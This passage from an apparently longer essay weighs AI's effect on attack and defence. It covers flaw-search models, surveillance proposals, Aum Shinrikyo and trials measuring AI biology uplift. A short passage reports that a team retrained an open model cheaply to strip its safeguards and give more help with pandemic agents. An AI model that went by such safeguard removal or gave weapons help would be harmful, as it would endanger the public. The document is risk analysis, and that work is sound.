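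One of their models covers the search for unknown flaws in software. The attacker and the defender search a system with *N* flaws separately and at random. The attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*. The table applies this formula to a system with 1,000 flaws and a defender who always puts in 100 times the attacker's effort.

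| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 990 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The defender is 100 times stronger in every row, but as both sides put in more effort, the attacker's chances first rise and then fall sharply. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, extra effort lets the attacker find gaps that the defender hasn't reached. Later, the defender has covered nearly everything, and the attacker mostly finds flaws that can no longer be exploited. In this model, a hundredfold advantage matters less than how much of the system the defender has covered.

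Programmers add new flaws all the time, which the model leaves out, so the defender also has to find flaws faster than they appear. The model also assumes that the attacker and defender search independently. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender.

They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a line that covers the whole frontier is worth much more than two lines that each cover half. France fortified much of its eastern border before the Second World War but not its border with Belgium, and the German plan depended on that gap.

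Defenders don't always catch up, however. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, and every missile they miss strikes the ship. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through. If the enemy fires 10, two or three hit the ship. If the enemy fires 100 and the ship still fires two interceptors at each, about 25 hit. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be able to form such a wall, since they can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, but they call this far from certain. If drones can do this, very large defensive swarms would make the officers' bid for power harder.

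Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, but their reasoning suggests that the result depends on the kind of defence. Most vaccines and drugs work against particular diseases, so defenders who rely on them would have to cover an unknown number of diseases that someone might create. Clean air and good masks block the route by which many diseases spread, so defenders who rely on those would have to cover a large but finite number of buildings and people. The protection needn't be perfect, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

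### A dangerous interval

If the attacker's advantage peaks and then declines, the world still has to get past the peak. Maxwell Tabarrok's 2023 essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues from history that new technology seldom shifts the balance for long. A commenter replied that the essay's graph of war deaths per person uses a logarithmic scale and varies by several orders of magnitude. Even if the balance returns, the commenter would be unhappy to see pandemic deaths rise ten-thousandfold first. The sect also lacks a limit that may apply to wars, which the commenter guessed stay contained because people give up after a certain share of them have died.

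A short interval can be enough for domination too. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, points out that a group conquered during a rival's temporary advantage stays conquered after the advantage ends. States that expect their lead to be brief therefore have a reason to attack quickly.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that work on alignment could make the interval worse. He worries about "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and easy technologies that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. Superintelligent AI might find in a few years recipes that would otherwise have taken centuries to discover. Alignment makes such AI safer to sell, so companies pay for it and AI advances faster, but nobody has the same incentive to pay for protection against the recipes. Some users would also remove the alignment. Nielsen cites a team,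 including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, that retrained an openly released model for only a few hundred dollars so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

This counts against the aligned-defender argument, because the research that gives defenders reliable AI also gives attackers powerful AI sooner. Nielsen takes seriously the reply that institutions have dealt with thousands of new technologies as problems arose, and that this time they would have superintelligent help. He expects that approach to keep working for a while, but doubts that it can keep up later if capabilities improve very fast.

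His argument is strongest if companies would slow down when they couldn't align their systems. If they would build them anyway, less work on alignment would leave the attackers' AI almost as capable and the defenders' AI less trustworthy.

### Software and disease

Barak returned to the subject in July 2026, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, and reached different conclusions about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

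He thinks AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Much software is insecure because companies profit from new features, while the bugs often harm other people. If AI makes code almost free to write, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. AI could also help prove mathematically that complex programs are secure, and could give a hospital or small charity the round-the-clock security staff that it can't afford now. Attackers may adopt AI sooner, though, so he thinks some new kinds of attack could succeed in the short run.

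Barak has "less of a clear sense" of the balance for biological weapons. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as knowledge, and has to avoid detection while getting them. But he thinks many potential attackers could obtain the physical items, so a lack of knowledge may be what stops them. Because openly released models keep improving, he expects refusals by AI companies to delay attackers at best. He still thinks a large lead in compute could shift many contests in the defender's favour if used wisely. He is more cautious about biology here than in his answer to Greenblatt, though he disclaimed expertise there too.

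Other writers are less confident about cybersecurity. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who uses AI against whatever the defender does best, evading a defender who is good at detection or flooding one who is good at sorting alerts. The attacker's AI both strengthens the attack and weakens the defence. In the model, defenders can recover by comparing warning signs across all the systems they protect. If they do this fully, having more systems to protect is no longer a disadvantage.

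*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that only organisations that invest in defence will gain the eventual defensive advantage Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. The July 2025 analysis behind the "single domain theorem" rated offence as currently having a moderate advantage in cyber conflict and a strong one in biology, but called these ratings speculative.

The attacker's motives matter in these models as well. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. In one experiment, if the defender makes the best investment, the attacker gives up once effort costs 0.6 units. From 4 units upward, he gives up even if the defender invests nothing extra. A criminal who wants money might behave like this, but the sect would not.

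*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* questions whether an overall verdict on the balance is useful, because "balance" can refer to the likelihood of attack, the extent of the damage, or the difficulty of attacking. A change that made small attacks rarer but the largest ones deadlier could improve the balance in the first sense while worsening it in the second, which matters most for assessing the risk of destruction.

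### What prevention costs

If attackers have the advantage in biology for even a few years, somebody has to stop attacks before they begin. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks humans using AI are a greater danger than AI acting on its own, doubts that the less drastic options will keep working. Tight control has worked for nuclear weapons partly because so few technologies are that dangerous. Protective technology requires defenders to foresee the threats, and he thinks destroying things is generally easier than protecting them. He therefore considers ending privacy as a remaining option.

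Bostrom describes a surveillance system, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world output. Bostrom doesn't say that the benefits would outweigh the dangers. Because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give far less warning, he considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that this creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

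Every state would have to take part, so Bostrom's remedy also includes global governance strong enough to compel them. He adds that if the only goal were preventing devastation, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would in theory suffice. That superpower would have a decisive strategic advantage, which the officers were trying to get.

Bostrom suggests that designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system and by showing each official only the information they need. He also suggests that building a careful system in calm times might prevent a panicked rush to build a harsher one.

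Barak sketches such a panic. Job losses have already turned the public against AI when terrorists use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government stops the general release of new models, and the best AI is used only for the companies' own research and national security work. China responds with its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

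The ban in this story might well prevent another terrorist attack, but it also removes many of the aligned defenders. If officers inside the government attempted a coup, the courts, the press and the political opposition would have no comparable AI to help them resist. Barak therefore wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and he wants the bodies that oversee government to have strong AI.

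Some forms of control have worse drawbacks than others. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious or careless actors separately from the risk of "bad lock-in", which includes a stable global dictatorship.

| Response to advanced AI | Misuse | Bad lock-in | War |
|---|---|---|---|
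| Companies continue with little regulation | High | Mid | Mid |
| The US government races to control AI worldwide | Low | High | High |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Low | Mid | High |
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI together, then do so | Low | Mid | Low |

All three alternatives to light regulation reduce misuse, but only the American project increases the risk of lock-in. The threat of sabotage does, however, make war more likely, and a war could itself end in destruction that leaves nobody in control. The ratings are the judgements of authors who work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. Still, they are a reason to doubt that protection against terrorists always requires accepting a greater risk of tyranny.

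A shared system of control would be difficult to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes what it took to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, including a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. That effort was easier because a bomb requires enriched uranium. Inspectors trying to stop people from running a downloaded AI model would have no equally scarce material to look for.

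### Defences that are not worth capturing

One way to compare protective measures is by how much the officers would gain from capturing them. A national surveillance system would help them find everyone who might resist. Air filters in schools and offices, and masks that people already have at home, would give them almost nothing. Vaccine factories fall in between, since a regime could withhold the vaccine from its opponents.

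Barak and Bostrom both favour measures towards the harmless end of this range. Barak wants faster detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and better protective equipment, all of which would help against natural pandemics too. He also wants checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so that attackers with excellent AI still face physical obstacles. Somebody has to run those checks, but they require far less information about the public than making everyone wear a camera would. Bostrom recommends similar steps, including air filtration, as a first step. He warns that they would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

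Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Greenblatt describes people living in sealed laboratories, which suggests how burdensome defence against the worst pathogens might become. If ordinary protection can't stop those pathogens, some monitoring is probably unavoidable.

Barak proposes that AI monitor how people use AI. The monitors would follow clear rules about what they may report, the company would keep the data only for a strictly limited time, and no human would see it. A monitor that can report only a short list of dangers would be much less useful to the officers than a panopticon, as long as the officers couldn't change the list.

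## What past attackers wanted and achieved

How much protection the world needs depends partly on how many people are like the sect of thirty who wanted humanity to end. Few real groups have closely resembled it, and writers on the subject repeatedly cite the same one.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the movement's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) from interviews with former members, some of them on death row. The head of the biological programme did not speak to them, so they had to rely on what his colleagues remembered almost twenty years later.

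Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, began with a yoga studio. By 1985 he was claiming a mission to save the world, and he later taught that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could prevent the coming apocalypse. At the end of 1989 he had 390. By then he spoke of saving only his followers and had decided to hasten the apocalypse. But Danzig and colleagues report that he saw the parliamentary election due in February 1990 as a chance to control Japan without attacking anyone. If he lost, he would take it as a divine sign to proceed with the destruction. Aum put up 25 candidates and spent about $7 million. Asahara won 1,783 of some 500,000 votes, and afterwards he ordered his lieutenants to obtain a biological toxin.

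Asahara wanted to rule and was also ready to destroy. Aum's leaders eventually gave themselves ministries of finance, health and foreign affairs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara preached that only his followers would survive. Ord calls Aum perhaps the best example of a group that sought the destruction of humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad denies this in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), saying the research record is clear enough that Ord should not have repeated the claim. Thorstad is right if "destruction" means extinction, but in what Asahara preached, everyone outside Aum would still die.

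Asahara turned to mass killing after losing an election. This is a difficulty for the aligned-defender argument, because defenders who reliably beat would-be rulers might push a few of them toward mass killing too. The evidence for this is weak, since it is a single case and Asahara's followers had already committed several murders before the election.

### Why Aum fell short

Aum had plenty of resources. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and millions of dollars for unconventional weapons. A University of Pittsburgh lecture cites higher estimates of 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide and a net worth of about $1.5 billion. Yet the biological programme apparently harmed nobody. In 1990 members tried to poison people around the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two US naval bases, and the authorities didn't notice. Further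 attempts in 1993 also failed. Aum did kill people with sarin, and CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the deaths from the Tokyo attack and an earlier one in Matsumoto at 20.

Some of the reasons were organisational. About a dozen leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, which helped keep it secret but cut them off from people who knew more. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma. Asahara also gave money and authority to people who could not judge the work well and who exaggerated their progress to please him.

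The police pursued Aum half-heartedly but still did a lot of damage to its weapons program. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's other leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their facilities. This supports Barak's view that detection matters more than refusal, since even an investigation into a land purchase delayed Aum by more than a year.

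AI could ease the trade-off between secrecy and skill, because a group that gets expertise from an AI model doesn't have to recruit a stranger who might talk. But if a company runs the model, the company might discover the group. AI would help less with a leader who only wants to hear good news.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from Aum's failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many had alleged. Bleek agrees that several obstacles would each have been enough to stop Aum, but he blames its bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task. Danzig drew a darker lesson from Aum's persistence, comparing such groups in Fox News' *Study* to people playing Russian roulette, who keep pulling the trigger until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded". Asahara's theory was that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to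 make groups like his waste their time.

### Al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda also wanted unconventional weapons. Osama bin Laden told an interviewer in 1998 that acquiring weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the group's biological work in Afghanistan was further along than US intelligence had believed before the 2001 invasion, but the work never led to an attack. Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that al-Qaeda's goal is to change humanity rather than destroy it, and that even suicide bombers die so that their own group can survive.

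In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before any trial. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If Ivins sent the letters, the attacker had rare expertise and a laboratory but probably did not want to kill large numbers of people. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, and investigators suspected that Ivins wanted to revive support for his vaccine research.

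Bleek counts the 2001 anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo's efforts as the only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and release biological weapons of this kind. Aum's leaders wanted to cause mass death but lacked the skill, while the sender of the letters had the skill and used it to kill five people.

### Who should be left alive

Torres asks what sort of person would press a doomsday button if every citizen had one. Such a person would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. The first condition rules out states and political terrorists, because they value their own survival. Torres can only guess how people would use a power they never had, but thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed the button. Torres also thinks that isolated people with private grievances may be the largest group who would press it.

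Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, also find it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. They take comfort from the fact that one person can rarely do it alone. A group needs a shared belief, and few beliefs lead to wanting everyone dead. They describe three that could:

- *Cathartic utopianism* holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Aum is an example.
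- *Extreme environmentalism* holds that humans, or at least their civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can flourish.
- *Strong negative utilitarianism* holds that reducing suffering is what matters, which could imply that ending all life would be a kindness. No violent group has explicitly adopted it.

Most terrorists have none of these beliefs because they "have constituencies and things they want to achieve", as Kallenborn explained in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023).

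*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes attackers' aims from their motives and lists four aims. The table gives a rough match for each.

| Aim | Example | Intended survivors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | RISE, a radical environmental group | A small band of revolutionaries | No deaths |
| Destroy civilisation | Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | People living without modern technology | Three deaths |
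| Start an apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo | Aum's followers | About 20 deaths from sarin |
| Cause human extinction | Gaia Liberation Front | Nobody | A manifesto |

Only the Gaia Liberation Front shared the aim of the sect in the story. RISE and Aum expected their own people to inherit the Earth, so defenders may be able to deter some groups like them.

People who only want power are much more common. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that if a permanent world dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, the suspects also include anyone like Hitler or Stalin. They add that a would-be ruler might start a cataclysmic war so that a chosen elite could take over, but would have no reason to let an asteroid destroy the planet.

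A weak attacker might also sabotage a defence. In Kallenborn and Ackerman's example, someone who wants humanity to end gets a job at NASA and wrecks a mission to deflect an asteroid. This takes little skill, but it works only if a catastrophe is already on its way. They judge the chance of terrorists causing existential harm to be "extremely low" in the near to medium term, though they expect that advances such as AI could lower the barriers considerably.

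### Ability and motive in one person

These cases partly support Amodei's claim that the people able to cause mass death have rarely wanted to. He names Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician, and Ivins as exceptions who became famous because they were so unusual. He also mentions Aum, but wrongly calls Seiichi Endo its leader. Endo was the virologist who ran its biological programme.

Aum fits the claim less well than he suggests. Its inner circle included an astrophysics graduate, an engineer who had left Japan's space agency after a month, a chemist with a master's degree and a young doctor. They had promising careers and a lot to lose. However, they had joined to meditate, and Asahara gave them a motive to kill only later.

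The doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, became a monk in August 1989 and in early November helped murder a lawyer who had criticised Aum, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. The killings left him depressed, and Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. When Danzig and colleagues later asked Nakagawa whether any of the violence that followed had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it hadn't. A group can therefore combine ability and motive by recruiting capable people and then corrupting them.

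Amodei also has to explain why many known terrorists are fairly well educated. He answers that if an attack is so difficult that only skilled people can succeed, those who succeed will be skilled, however rarely skilled people want to attack. This reasoning is sound, but it also means that a list of successful attackers can't show whether skilled people are less likely than others to want to attack.

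His warning doesn't depend on that. Suppose one person in a million belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and one in 10,000 has the necessary skill. If the traits were unrelated, the expected number of people with both, among 8 billion, would be 0.8. If AI raised the share of people with the skill to one in a hundred, that number would rise to 80. If willing people are currently ten times less likely than others to be skilled, and AI also removes that gap, the number rises from 0.08 to 80. These figures are invented, and the trials that measure AI's uplift are a better guide to how much skill it adds.

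AI could also remove the protection that comes from attackers needing a group. Kallenborn and Ackerman's short list of dangerous ideologies matters because the members of a group have to agree on an ideology. A person who needs only an AI's help can act on a private delusion.

Interest in biological weapons is low, but that might change too. Amodei observes that murderers copy each other. He notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings became more common from the 1990s, without any new technology to explain the change. A single well-publicised biological attack could similarly lead others to copy it.

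### How fast the defenders moved

COVID-19 tested how well defenders could respond to a pandemic. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Britain began vaccinating the public just over eleven months later, on 8 December 2020. By then, governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths. The organisation later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, including those it caused indirectly. Most of those deaths came in 2021, when vaccines already existed.

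Making and distributing vaccines therefore mattered at least as much as inventing them. Restrictions can work sooner than vaccines. Thorstad cites an estimate that measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province had reduced cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. The eleven months are a benchmark rather than a forecast, because people might comply more strictly with restrictions if the disease were deadlier, and better AI might shorten every stage.

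### What a short record can support

Many people have had advanced training in biology, and almost none of them have used it to attack anyone. Thorstad uses this kind of evidence in a broader case against Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. Thorstad accepts most of the facts in Ord's chapter, including laboratory leaks, cheaper biotechnology and weak treaties, but argues that none of them justifies an estimate anywhere near that high. In his view, Ord shows that more people will have access to powerful techniques, but not that those techniques will enable anyone to end civilisation.

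Thorstad adds that the Soviet Union employed about 9,000 scientists on biological weapons and still, according to an expert he quotes, never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle. This is strong evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, but weaker evidence about extinction, because an army wants a weapon it can aim and control and the sect would not need one. In *Epistemics (Part 2)*, Thorstad also objects that effective altruists, who often worry about such risks, always cite Aum when they need an example of people who want to kill everyone.

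A reader of Thorstad's post on Ord replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. The reply is correct, but the same argument could defend almost any prediction about 2085. It shows that the past can't rule out Ord's figure, but it gives no reason to believe that figure. Thorstad's criticism is also limited, because a badly supported estimate isn't necessarily too high.

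Kallenborn and Ackerman also note that if terrorists ever destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to study the case. Researchers can learn only from failures, and a successful attacker might be quite unlike the people who failed. There are very few failures to study. Even if 20 independent groups had made serious attempts with equal chances of success and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt could have been as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.86^20).

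Past cases are more informative about how often people try. Suppose a million people had the relevant training at any given time over the past 25 years, and one of them carried out a deadly attack. That would be one attack for every 25 million person-years. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people who were no more violent than trained biologists, the world could expect about four attacks a year. Amodei would expect the newcomers to be more violent, though many might lack the patience for an attack. But the attack behind this calculation killed five people, and the man investigators blamed already worked in a laboratory that stored anthrax.

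## What trials and deployed systems show about attackers and defenders

The number of people who could carry out an attack depends partly on how much AI can add to their skills. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much AI help increases a person's chance of completing a task. To measure it, they recruit volunteers, randomly split them into two groups and give AI to only one. The other group usually has the internet. Because the split is random, a large difference between the groups can't be explained by keener volunteers choosing to use AI.

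Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they pick a harmless task that requires similar skills. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that AI improves performance, which trials don't always show.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks, they worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that stood in for reconstructing a virus. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and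 OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The people judging the results didn't know who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The 77 forecasters and experts surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected more of the AI group to succeed, with a median prediction of 27%.

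So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the fact, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

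Volunteers with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Another is that the AI often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after they and others at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND went through the volunteers' chats and notebooks. At one planning stage that required only a computer, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them went on to succeed at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan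 was about 41%, rather than 21%.

Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so correct advice might not have helped everyone as much. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 2025 result probably understates what the same volunteers could do now. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and helped run the trial, noted that companies released four new leading models during that time, and it called for a new trial every six months.

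### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also tried four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The design was looser than in the laboratory trial, because the researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

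The AI working alone often did better than the novices using it, so some of them must have ignored or spoiled good answers.

One of the problem sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Answering correctly requires identifying every true statement in a list, which is one reason scores are low. Experts averaged 22.1%. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% when Anthropic tested it in April 2026.

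The volunteers in the Cambridge laboratory had o3, but about one in twenty finished. A model can therefore beat almost every virologist on the test without enabling a beginner to do the laboratory work. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

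### Biologists with AI

AI companies publish some of their own trials in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no such trial from six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

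To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise and gave them 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult task. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the plan | Plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
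| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But even the best plan had two critical failures, so none would have worked. A score can improve by a third while the chance of success stays at zero. That chance could then rise suddenly if a later model removed the last few errors.

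Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the AI and likely to work. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5 and five teams of three, and again every plan had critical gaps. According to the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no report in a related exercise had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts that this model is probably not past the threshold for dangerous capability, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a model that is.

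These trials are small, they rely on graders' opinions, and the company running them sells the product. They also differ in what they compare. In the trial that the Beam report describes, 20 people worked with either the new model or another AI model, and the trial found no material uplift. This comparison measures what one more model adds to the AI people already have, which could be close to nothing even if AI as a whole helps a great deal.

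### From one step to a catastrophe

Hong and colleagues gave the volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to get these without attracting attention, then combine the tasks, which the volunteers did separately, into one project. Even making a working virus would be far from causing a catastrophe, since most viruses could not kill on that scale and health agencies would respond.

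Modest help at each step could add up, though. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a novice has an even chance of completing each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If AI makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, the chance rises to 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, which is 29 times as high. If the attack also has an eleventh step, at which AI doesn't help and only one person in a thousand succeeds, AI still multiplies the chance of finishing by 29, but only to about 0.003%.

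The example uses invented numbers and assumes independent steps. The Cambridge trial showed no sign that AI's help adds up across tasks in this way. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at all three core tasks 1.3 times as likely, about the same as for a single task, but too few people finished to settle the question.

### Which attackers matter most

Most of the public trials involve novices, because novices are numerous and Amodei's "disturbed loner" is one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on novices' clumsiness. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills.

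Others think people with some training deserve more attention because they start closer to success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone attackers mainly gain information from AI and still struggle with the physical work, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. States may gain least in relative terms because they already have the experts, but a small improvement in their capabilities could matter more.

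The dispute depends partly on how many novices and how many specialists would attempt an attack. Suppose AI makes everyone 2.5 times as likely to succeed, raising a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.25% and a specialist's from 20% to 50%. AI would then add twice as many successes among specialists as among novices if a hundred novices tried for every specialist, but five times as many among novices as among specialists if a thousand did.

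The trained attackers seem the greater worry for destruction that humanity could not recover from, because that task is much harder than anything the novices attempted. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview fit this view. Experts working with the model could put together largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, and the median expert judged that it saved meaningful time. Anthropic sets one threshold for models that help people who have basic training to produce known weapons, and another for models that could replace the rare experts needed for new ones.

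Trials with experts are scarce, however. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work requires closer oversight. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR considers that kind of trial easier to run than one with experts.

Records of real use add a little evidence. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Much research of this kind also has peaceful uses, so these were not necessarily attempted attacks. The cases show that the kind of monitoring Barak recommended sometimes detects such research, and that the people it detects can be trained scientists. They can't show how many people the monitoring missed,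 or what anyone did with a model running on their own computer.

### Defenders with a head start

Trials of defenders are rarer still. In one exercise with Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with AI specialists and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken about 72 working days without AI, but no pair worked without AI, so the time saved is only an estimate. Anthropic also treated the result as the strongest sign in any of its tests that the model might help attackers, since the same skill can be used for attack or defence.

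In cybersecurity, defenders already use the best AI. When Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argued that general release would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. By June, the public could use a version that passes some risky requests to a weaker model, while a small group of defenders got one with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access.

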